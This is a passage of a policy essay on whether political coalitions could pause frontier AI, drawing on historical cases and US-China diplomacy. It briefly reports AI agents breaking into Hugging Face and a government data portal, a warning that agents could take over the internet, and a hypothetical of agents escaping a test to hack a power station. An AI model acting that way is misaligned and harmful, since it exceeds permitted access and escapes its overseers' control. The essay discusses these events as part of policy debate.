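Opponents of the supersonic plane could end the project by getting Congress to stop funding it, so they didn't have to agree on a law about supersonic flight. In March 1971 the House voted 217 to 203 to cut off the money, and the Senate agreed by 51 to 46. A new rule had just made representatives' individual votes on such amendments public, so they could no longer support the plane quietly. The House voted in May to restore the funding, but the Senate refused, and the project ended because both chambers had to approve the money.

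Boeing did not continue the project with its own money, and no American supersonic airliner has entered service since. In 1973 regulators also banned civil supersonic flights over land, a rule that stood until Donald Trump ordered its repeal in 2025. The warning about foreign rivals proved largely wrong. Concorde carried passengers from 1976 to 2003, but only British Airways and Air France bought it, with heavy support from their governments. A Chinese frontier AI model is unlikely to do so badly.

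In 1973 the state government chose Wyhl, a village among vineyards on the Rhine in south-west Germany, as the site of a nuclear plant. The winegrowers, who mostly voted for the governing Christian Democrats, feared that vapour from the cooling towers would bring fog and spoil the grapes. Students from nearby Freiburg joined them in opposing the plant. Many of the students were on the radical left and opposed nuclear power or capitalism in general. Protesters also came from Alsace, across the river.

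Wyhl itself voted by 55% to sell the land. Work began in February 1975, and demonstrators occupied the site the next day. The police removed them, but on 23 February some 28,000 people gathered, and many broke back in and stayed for months. In 1977 a court withdrew the licence on safety grounds. A higher court overruled it in 1982, but after another large demonstration the state's premier, Lothar Späth, said the plant was not needed for the time being. The utility never built it, and the site is now a nature reserve.

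The students would probably have lost without the winegrowers, because Hans Filbinger, the premier in 1975, could treat left-wing students as troublemakers but needed the votes of conservative farmers. A similar alliance failed at Brokdorf, near Hamburg. Locals and left-wing activists held larger protests there, some of them violent, but the reactor opened in 1986.

The winegrowers got all they wanted at Wyhl, but the students had a larger aim and got only one reactor fewer. Another reactor in the same state, at Neckarwestheim, opened in 1989. Germany closed its last nuclear plants only in 2023, after the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima and four decades of campaigning by a Green party that grew partly out of protests like this one. The outcome fits Leicht's warning fairly well, since the students got less from the joint victory than the winegrowers did, though they lost nothing by taking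 part.

### The nuclear freeze

In 1980 the defence analyst Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, with mutual verification. This proposal is the closest of the five cases to an AI pause because it asked two rivals to halt a whole field of work at its current level. It was simple enough to discuss at a town meeting, as Forsberg intended.

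Pacifists supported the nuclear freeze on principle, doctors because they could not treat the victims of a nuclear war, and many Catholic bishops because they thought such a war could not be just. Others objected to the cost of the weapons. Some Republicans also supported the freeze, including Senator Mark Hatfield of Oregon. In November 1980, 30 of the 33 western Massachusetts towns that voted for Ronald Reagan for president approved the freeze on the same day.

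In June 1982 between half a million and a million people marched for disarmament in New York. That year voters in nine of the ten states that held ballots on a nuclear weapons freeze approved it. The House passed a non-binding resolution for the freeze in May 1983 by 278 to 149, after members had amended it so that the freeze would lapse if cuts in weapons did not follow within a reasonable time. Later that month the House voted to release money for the new MX missile, and some supporters of the freeze voted in favour. The Senate shelved its own version of the resolution in October.

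Many moderates borrowed the word "freeze" rather than condemn the proposal. In 1982 the senators Henry Jackson, a Democrat, and John Warner, a Republican, proposed a freeze "at equal and sharply reduced levels". This allowed the United States to build more weapons first, and Reagan supported it. Other senators proposed a "build-down", in which each side would retire more than one old warhead for every new one. This differs slightly from what Leicht predicts, but it was no better for the campaign, because a politician could tell voters he was for a freeze while voting for missiles. An AI company that is "for pacing" could do something similar.

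The nuclear freeze never happened, so its defenders point to its indirect effects. Reagan opened talks on long-range missiles in 1982, and in 1987 he and Mikhail Gorbachev agreed to scrap a whole class of shorter-range ones. The historian Lawrence Wittner gives public pressure much of the credit. Reagan's admirers credit his military build-up, and others credit Gorbachev, who had his own reasons for wanting to cut military spending.

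The timing suggests that the movement did more to help start the talks than to shape their result. Reagan began to speak much more warmly about arms control when the campaign was at its height, but the campaign had largely faded by 1987. Most voters supported the freeze, but many of them voted in 1984 for Reagan, who opposed it. He beat Walter Mondale, who had endorsed it, in 49 of the 50 states.

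### Why Congress never banned human cloning

In 1997 Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a sheep they had cloned from an adult sheep's cell. About nine in ten Americans opposed cloning a human being and almost nobody in Congress defended it, but Congress still has not banned it.

In reproductive cloning, a doctor would place a cloned human embryo in a womb so that a baby could be born. In research cloning, scientists destroy the embryo by taking its stem cells, which they hope to use to treat disease.

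Opponents of abortion wanted to ban both, because they thought it wrong to create an embryo in order to destroy it. A few feminists and environmentalists on the left took their side, at least for a time. Judy Norsigian, who helped write the women's health book *Our Bodies, Ourselves*, worried that researchers would need eggs from many women, who would have to take risky hormones to produce them. The activist Jeremy Rifkin feared a market in designed children.

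Patients' groups, universities and biotechnology firms wanted to ban only reproductive cloning. The Republican senator Orrin Hatch agreed with them, though he opposed abortion.

The US House voted 265 to 162 in 2001 to ban all human cloning, and passed a complete ban again in 2003. In the Senate, neither a complete ban nor one limited to reproductive cloning could get 60 votes. Opponents of abortion would not vote for the partial ban because it would in effect have required scientists to destroy the embryos they made, and supporters of the research would not vote for the complete one. Reproductive cloning therefore stayed legal under federal law, even though nearly everyone opposed it. The United Nations had the same dispute and in 2005 passed a non-binding declaration that 34 countries voted against.

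Britain already allowed research cloning under licence. When a court ruling exposed a gap in the law in November 2001, Parliament banned reproductive cloning within three weeks.

No one is reliably known to have cloned a baby. The procedure is dangerous, few people want it, several states ban it, and a standing restriction on federal money for embryo research discouraged scientists from working on it. Then in 2007 researchers learned to turn ordinary human skin cells into something very like embryonic stem cells, which removed much of the reason for research cloning. Human cloning stayed undeveloped without the law that everybody wanted, mostly because there was so little demand for it, and a pause on AI could not rely on demand being that low.

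### How DuPont changed sides

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were cheap, stable chemicals that companies used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs were drifting up to the ozone layer and destroying it. The ozone layer shields people from radiation that causes skin cancer. DuPont, which made about a quarter of the world's CFCs, disputed the science but promised to stop making them if the evidence became convincing.

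The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. A few other countries did the same, but the larger European producers carried on. American manufacturers and their customers then organised against further rules. When the Reagan administration seemed unlikely to impose them, DuPont cut back its research into substitutes.

In 1985 British scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Environmental groups had sued to make the US government regulate CFCs, and in 1986 DuPont supported international limits on them. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required countries to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century and restricted trade with countries that refused to join. Reagan supported the treaty over the objections of some of his own officials, and the Senate approved it unanimously. In March 1988, after new evidence that ozone was also thinning over populated regions,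 DuPont said it would stop making CFCs. Later amendments moved rich countries' deadline for ending production to 1996. Every member of the United Nations has joined, the treaty is still in force, and the ozone layer is slowly recovering.

The partners had different motives. Environmentalists wanted to prevent cancers, and diplomats wanted a treaty. DuPont may have wanted to replace a cheap product with expensive ones it could patent, which would make it one of Bruce Yandle's bootleggers. The policy scholar Edward Parson doubted that explanation, since DuPont had no good substitutes ready when it changed its position. DuPont did expect American rules anyway, and a treaty would at least bind its European competitors too.

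DuPont could afford to lose CFCs, which brought in about 2% of its revenue, but it changed sides only after the government had shown it might act and the evidence had become very hard to deny.

The ozone case is the strongest historical evidence against Leicht's claim that second best is worst. The 1978 spray-can ban was domestic and partial, but it did not ruin the chances of a treaty. It also gave American companies that had already lost one market a reason to want the same rules for everyone else. The first version of the treaty was weak too, and governments strengthened it several times. But AI improves much faster than the spray cans European firms kept making, so a country that kept training AI during an American pause could end up well ahead.

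### What separated the winners from the losers

| Case | Target | Instrument | Alternative for the industry | Did the partners agree on scope? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supersonic airliner | One aircraft | Defunding | Ordinary jets | Yes | Cancelled in 1971, with no American successor |
| Wyhl | One reactor | Occupation, lawsuits | Other sites | On that site only | Never built, but others were |
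| Nuclear freeze | A whole field, in two countries | Advisory votes | None | On the slogan, less on the text | No freeze; disputed effect on later treaties |
| Human cloning | One technique with two uses | Prohibition | None until 2007 | No | No federal law |
| CFCs | A family of chemicals | Treaty with growing cuts | New chemicals | Yes, in stages | Nearly complete phase-out |
| Frontier AI pause | A whole field | Prohibition | Existing models; inference-only chips | No | – |

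Five famous cases are too few to estimate the odds that a coalition of political opponents will stop a technology, and people tend to remember the technologies that caused a fight. But the differences between the cases make sense.

Single projects are easier to stop because the coalition partners need not agree about anything else. Friedman could side with the Sierra Club against one aeroplane without accepting its views on cars. But the industry can still build something else, or somewhere else, as the German utilities did.

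What happens when the coalition fails to agree matters at least as much. Congress had to keep voting to fund the airliner, so a deadlock would have ended the project. Deadlocks over cloning and the freeze changed nothing. The airliner's opponents had the advantage of a blocking coalition only because the government was paying for the plane. If Boeing had been able to afford to build it alone, Proxmire would have needed a law to stop it, and environmentalists and free-market economists are very unlikely to have agreed on one.

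How hard an industry fought depended on what else it could sell. DuPont could sell other chemicals, and Boeing could sell other aircraft. Missile makers had nothing comparable to offer the Pentagon, so they fought the nuclear freeze to the end.

### How much of this applies to frontier AI?

Defunding worked best against earlier technologies, but it is mostly unavailable against frontier AI because private investors pay for it, so Congress can't cancel a training run by cutting its budget. Governments do give the industry tax breaks, building permits and connections to the electricity grid, and a coalition could block those without its members sharing a view of AI. Local campaigns already do this. As Landes puts it, though, a town that votes down a data center is deciding about permits and costs rather than AI, much as the winegrowers of Wyhl were protecting their grapes.

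The Sanders and Casar bill would reverse the default by requiring companies to get a federal department's approval before releasing a model. Government inaction would then keep a model from being released. That would put a coalition that can only block government action in a strong position, but the coalition would first have to get the bill passed.

Passing the bill requires agreement on scope, which looks like a problem for frontier AI, as it was for cloning. Steve Bannon, who wants executive action instead, told the Pro-Human Assembly that legislation would be "enormously complicated" (Shepard and Birnbaum, 2026, *AI Fears pair Bernie with Bannon*). Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona, who supports the bill's aims, has asked for a pause, a new regulator and a permanent ban on superintelligence all at once. Critics object to the bill's breadth. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’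 ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) argues that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would forbid.

Britain's approach to cloning suggests a compromise: ban the part nearly everyone opposes and license the rest. A law against superintelligence alone might attract people who would never vote to pause ordinary frontier models. But people who fear superintelligence have a good reason to refuse this compromise, because a company training a better model may not find out that it has built superintelligence until the training is finished. A scientist can't clone a baby by accident, since someone has to put the embryo in a womb.

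It is less clear whether an AI company could do what DuPont did. As with CFCs, a handful of firms dominate, and at least two of them say they want common rules. The financial resemblance is weaker. Google could lose its best models and still sell advertising, but Anthropic sells little else. Chip makers could switch to inference-only chips under a hardwired pause, so in principle Nvidia has the best substitute. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, doesn't seem interested. "Run as fast as you can," he said in September, according to Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026).

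Amodei left himself a way to change sides. In his November essay, quoted by Common Dreams, he says that if Anthropic ever stopped believing that AI could be built safely, "we would stop". DuPont made a similar promise in the 1970s, and senators held the company to it in 1988, after scientists had measured the damage from the ground and from satellites. AI has had alarming incidents but nothing that every laboratory accepts as proof of the larger danger, and Anthropic would judge for itself when its condition had been met.

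The ozone campaign also had a lot of time. The treaty came thirteen years after the first warning, and rich countries didn't stop making CFCs until more than twenty years after it. The damage built up slowly enough that the phase-out was still worthwhile. If Amodei is even roughly right about how soon AI agents could take over the internet, a coalition for a pause can't count on passing a weak law first and strengthening it over a decade.

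## Would nationalists elsewhere accept a pause, and could rival states agree on one?

None of the main nationalist parties in Britain, France, Germany, Italy or India is known to support a pause on frontier AI. The two that govern, in Italy and India, are subsidising AI. The others complain mostly about regulation or dependence on foreign companies. Their views matter less than those of the American and Chinese governments, because companies in those two countries lead the field. The two governments resumed official talks about AI's dangers in 2026, but by early December they had not agreed to limit what anyone may train.

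### National champions

No national parliament is known to have voted on pausing frontier AI, so nationalist parties have never had to take a side. The best evidence of whether they would accept a pause is what they have done about AI in general.

Giorgia Meloni's party, Brothers of Italy, leads a government that got an AI law through the Senate in September 2025 by 77 votes to 55. The law doesn't restrict training, though American nationalists who worry about children would like much of it. It sets prison terms of one to five years for people who cause harm by spreading deepfakes, and it requires a parent's consent for children under 14 to use AI. It also makes up to €1 billion available for investment in AI, cybersecurity and telecoms companies.

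India's BJP-led government approved a programme worth about $1.25 billion in 2024 to provide computing power and fund Indian AI models. Its November 2025 guidelines include "innovation over restraint" among seven principles and propose no new AI law for now. The government banned the Chinese app TikTok in 2020, but Prime Minister Narendra Modi welcomed Google's plan to spend $15 billion on an Indian data-centre hub.

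The opposition parties have said less, and Alternative for Germany (AfD), France's National Rally and Reform UK have no known position on a pause. AfD politicians attack the European Union's AI Act as overregulation, and the party welcomed Elon Musk's support in the 2025 election. National Rally wants "digital sovereignty", which includes keeping French data from American companies. Reform UK has promised to repeal Britain's Online Safety Act.

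Gawain Towler, a former head of press for Reform, gives some idea of how a British nationalist might think about a pause. In *The Question the Machine Asks*, he distrusts much about thinking machines and would have preferred to wait another century for them, but he writes that the technology "will not slow to suit English comfort or my own". He makes the very populist complaint that an unelected venture capitalist wrote Labour's AI plan, and also complains that Labour cancelled a supercomputer and has not found enough electricity for its data centres. He is one commentator, and his views aren't party policy.

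Parties that resent American AI companies usually want a national AI company instead. A pause that froze every developer at its current level would make the American lead permanent. But a pause that capped all developers near the level of today's best models would let Mistral, the leading French developer, keep training until it caught up. French nationalists could therefore support this kind of pause for the same reason American nationalists would oppose it, though the National Rally is not known to have made this argument.

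The AfD's views could also matter more than Germany's AI industry would suggest, because a hardwired pause would depend on the lithography machines that use Zeiss's mirrors. The German government could therefore help enforce a pause or obstruct it.

### Britain's campaign for a ban

Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, reported that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Prime Minister Andy Burnham to back a superintelligence ban proposed by Labour MP Alex Sobel. That is about one in twenty members of the two houses. Burnham's Labour government replied that a ban was not the right approach.

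Burnham agrees with much of the campaigners' account of the problem. He told MPs that AI was at a "tipping point" and had come much closer in recent months to building its own successors, according to the Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). Britain will lead the G20 group of large economies in 2027, and he wants G20 members to sign a "Manchester compact" on AI that November. If Dario Amodei's warning about AI agents taking over the internet within 6 to 12 months is right, the compact will come too late.

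It is also unclear what the compact would require. Burnham has spoken of global principles, transparency and human control. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) described a government struggling to agree on how far its rules should go.

Britain has less to lose from a pause than the United States, because it has much less of the industry. But its AI Security Institute depends on American companies for special access to their models. In Hughes's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*, the former minister Darren Jones suggests that this is partly why Burnham wants to stay in step with Washington. Norway and Finland are leading an effort to write global rules, and more than 20 countries support it, including Germany and Canada. Burnham declined to join, though Jones thought he could have done so without losing the access.

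### "China will overlap us"

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, made the standard case against a pause on CNN on 13 September 2026: "We cannot put a moratorium on this because China will overlap us" (ChinaTechNews, *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race*, 2026). WKAR quotes him as calling losing the AI race "a threat to every single American".

The argument is strongest if a lead in AI could be decisive. Trump seems to think it could be. "Whoever wins SI wins," he said in November, using his abbreviation for "super intelligence", his preferred name for AI (Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*). If the first country to build a much better system could disable its rival's defences, the loser could not undo its mistake by changing the law later. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations told a panel that the United States is ahead but that China is close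 enough to believe it can catch up (VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*). If so, even a short American pause might give away the lead.

Johnson went further after Xi Jinping's visit to Washington later that month and called opposition to data centres a "Chinese psyop". According to Attack of the Fanboy's *What Do Americans Think About AI Data Centers?*, the evidence for this was that the social network X had found a suspected Chinese network of about 200,000 fake accounts, of which roughly 200 had posted material that could affect the debate over AI and energy. So few accounts can't explain why most Americans would oppose a data centre near their homes.

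Lord Hunt of Kings Heath, a Labour peer, makes the main reply to the race argument in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*. He argues that a government racing for military advantage could lose control of its own military systems, and that "no nation has an interest in this outcome." This reply suits nationalists because it doesn't depend on concern for foreigners. An American who cares only about America has a reason to fear an American system that nobody can control.

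Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that AI attacks come from Chinese models and that the best defence is for American laboratories to stay ahead. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government data portal in 2026, so a lead over China does not protect anyone from accidents at American companies.

### When does a government prefer to race?

In this example, a home country and an equally strong rival can each race or pause. The home government gains 40 points if its country leads and loses 40 if the rival leads. It loses 400 if either country loses control of an AI system. If the danger is low, the chance of losing control is 1% when one country races and 2% when both do. If the danger is high, the chances are 15% and 20%. The table shows the home government's expected score.

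| Home country | Rival | Low danger | High danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pauses | Pauses | 0 | 0 |
| Races | Pauses | 40 − 4 = 36 | 40 − 60 = −20 |
| Pauses | Races | −40 − 4 = −44 | −40 − 60 = −100 |
| Races | Races | −8 | −80 |

When the danger is low, the home government does better by racing, whatever the rival does. It scores 36 instead of 0 if the rival pauses, and −8 instead of −44 if the rival races. The rival reasons the same way, so both race and score −8, although each would have scored 0 if both had paused.

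When the danger is high, the home government does best by copying its rival. It scores 0 for pausing and −20 for racing if the rival pauses, and −100 for pausing and −80 for racing if the rival races.

Johnson is therefore right about a one-sided pause in both columns. He would be wrong if the home country's own racing added more than ten percentage points to the danger, because the expected loss from racing (10% of 400, or 40, at that threshold) would then exceed the loss from falling behind, and the country should stop even if its rival did not. His argument also doesn't show that racing is better than a pause both countries keep.

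Nationalists may care more than other people about being ahead. If a government valued the lead at 80 points, counted a rival's lead as a loss of 80, and put the danger at 15%, it would score 20 by racing while its rival paused and 0 from a joint pause. It would race whatever the rival did. It would prefer to match a rival's pause only if it put the danger from its own racing above 20%. Two governments can therefore believe the same scientists and still choose differently because one cares more about being ahead.

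The numbers are invented, and the example leaves out medicines and other benefits of better AI, which would favour racing.

### What verification changes

The government in the high-danger column wants to pause only if its rival does too. If it can't check whether the rival has paused, and thinks there is an even chance that the rival will cheat, pausing and racing both have an expected score of −50. To prefer pausing, it must be more than 50% confident that the rival will pause too.

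If inspectors would catch cheating early enough for the home country to resume training, its score would be −82 instead of −100. Pausing would then be the better choice whenever the chance that the rival will comply is above about 9%, so even a government that deeply distrusts its rival could agree to pause.

Verification can also give a government that sees little danger a reason to pause. Without it, such a government could hope to race in secret while its rival pauses, for a payoff of 36. If verification means the rival would notice and start racing too, the choice is between a joint pause, with a payoff of 0, and a joint race, with a payoff of −8.

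But this assumes an even race. If the home government expects to win and values winning at 20 points, a joint race gives it 12, and it will refuse even a perfectly verified pause. Trump and Bessent both say the United States is ahead. American confidence may therefore be a bigger obstacle to a treaty than Chinese cheating, unless the US government comes to see the danger as high, which would lower the joint race's score to −60.

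Two governments that wanted inspections would still have to build the means of carrying them out. Paul Triolo, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that just to notify each other of accidents, the countries would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on which ones to pass on, and probably assign technical staff. Checking that a rival had stopped training would be much more intrusive.

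### What China says it wants

The Chinese government wants AI to be both widespread and controllable. In 2017 its State Council set a goal for China to become the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 aimed for more than 70% take-up of AI agents and smart devices by 2027. A safety framework issued the following month under the internet regulator's guidance discusses the risk of losing control of AI. No Chinese government document is known to propose a pause or a ban on superintelligence.

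A pause on training would interfere with the first goal more than the second, since people could keep adopting existing models. But China would probably object to how Western governments might enforce a pause. In its 2023 Global AI Governance Initiative, China called for AI to stay under human control and opposed "exclusive groups" and coercive measures that keep other countries from developing AI. Unless China had helped design it, Beijing could see a hardwired pause that began with Dutch and German machinery as another American chip restriction.

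China would also have to justify a pause to its own coalition. Asia Times (2026) reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at a conference in Shanghai in July 2026. Many of those countries joined in the hope of getting more AI.

### What Trump and Xi have agreed

Trump and Xi discussed AI at three meetings between May and November 2026.

| Meeting | Announced | Left open |
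|---|---|---|
| Beijing, May | A government dialogue on AI | Its form and members |
| Washington, September | Further talks by November; a channel for AI incidents | What counts as an incident, and who answers |
| Shenzhen, November | Human involvement in major military action; "joint guardrails" | What either would require, and how anyone would check |

American and Chinese officials discussed AI's risks in Geneva in May 2024, under Joe Biden. The first such talks under Trump took place shortly before Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026. The two governments then published almost the same text, which ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) sets side by side. The White House called the arrangement the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", and the Chinese State Council called it the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". Both said its purpose was to exchange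 views on risks and benefits.

The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* reports that the United States and China have agreed in principle to explore notifying each other of serious incidents. Such a channel could prevent a war that neither side wants. If an American company's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into a Chinese power station, Beijing might mistake it for an attack. A phone call from Washington would help only if Beijing believed it, and the two governments have yet to settle how the channel would work.

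Bessent announced the agreement on military AI on 20 November, the day after the Shenzhen meeting. According to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned human control of AI in general but no military limits. The article adds that Biden and Xi had agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about nuclear weapons in human hands, so the new promise extends an old one if China understands it as Bessent does. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither government has explained how the new promise would work in practice.

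Trump's own announcement could matter more. "Problem is, it may be too super," he told reporters the same day, and said that he and Xi would create joint guardrails, but he gave no details. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls the plan a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help China. He had also told Fox News that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but "not if it's going to destroy trillions of dollars of value". A pause might well destroy that much value, at least in share prices.

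The US and China now discuss AI through the same channel as trade. Bessent, who handles economic relations with China, set up the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. Analysts at Fudan University in Shanghai see a practical reason for this, since the trade teams already meet often. Sharing a channel also allows either side to exchange a safety measure for soybean purchases or access to chips. That could help produce a deal, but it could also lead negotiators to give up safety measures when they need something else.

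Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes it easier for him to approve talks, but Chan considers an arms-control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future" (The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*). McGuire thought September's modest results might be close to the most that US-China relations would allow. Trump and Xi were due to meet again in Miami in December.

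### Could a nationalist sell the deal?

Nationalist leaders may have an advantage in making peace with a rival. Richard Nixon had built his career on fighting communism before he went to China in 1972, so few Americans could accuse him of being soft on it. In survey experiments published in 2019, the political scientists Michaela Mattes and Jessica Weeks found that Americans had more confidence in a conciliatory policy when a hawkish president pursued it than when a dovish one did.

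Trump has some of Nixon's advantage. A treaty with China would need Republican votes in the new Senate, and Trump could probably deliver them more easily than a Democratic president could. Elbridge Colby, a Pentagon official known as a China hawk, is already defending the president's diplomacy. At a Nixon Foundation event on 1 December, he said, "We are not pursuing the strangulation of China" (The Korea Times, *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says*, 2026).

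Each government can also tell its own public that it is negotiating from strength. Bessent says the United States leads the race, while Asia Times reports that Chinese state media say Washington asked for talks because it feared losing. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026), former American officials also argue that the talks give Washington insight into China's progress and weaknesses. These arguments work well for a dialogue but less well for a pause, because voters who believe their country is winning will ask why it should stop.

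A hawk also has to convince people that the danger is real. Nixon never told Americans that the Soviet threat was imaginary, but in September Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a hoax. He could change his position, as he partly did in November, but supporters who believed him the first time might still think the danger is imaginary.

Inspections would be even harder for nationalists to accept. Trump told the United Nations in September that his country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control" for AI. American nationalists would object less to a treaty between the American and Chinese presidents than to a world agency, but they would strongly oppose letting Chinese inspectors into a Texas data centre. Steve Bannon wants Chinese researchers out of American laboratories altogether. Without inspectors, the two countries would need to rely on chips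 that report their own use, or on satellites and spies.

Xi Jinping is widely expected to secure a fourth term at the 2027 party congress. The Straits Times' *China's Xi plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia saga* suggests that the congress gives him a reason to keep relations with the United States stable. It might also make him reluctant to accept a limit that looked like an American victory.

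The deals these leaders make may not outlast them. "As long as you and I are in charge," Trump told Xi in Shenzhen, "we are never going to have a problem." Trump's term ends in January 2029. A ten-year pause that began in 2027 would have to survive at least eight years of other American presidents, any of whom might decide the United States could win the race after all.
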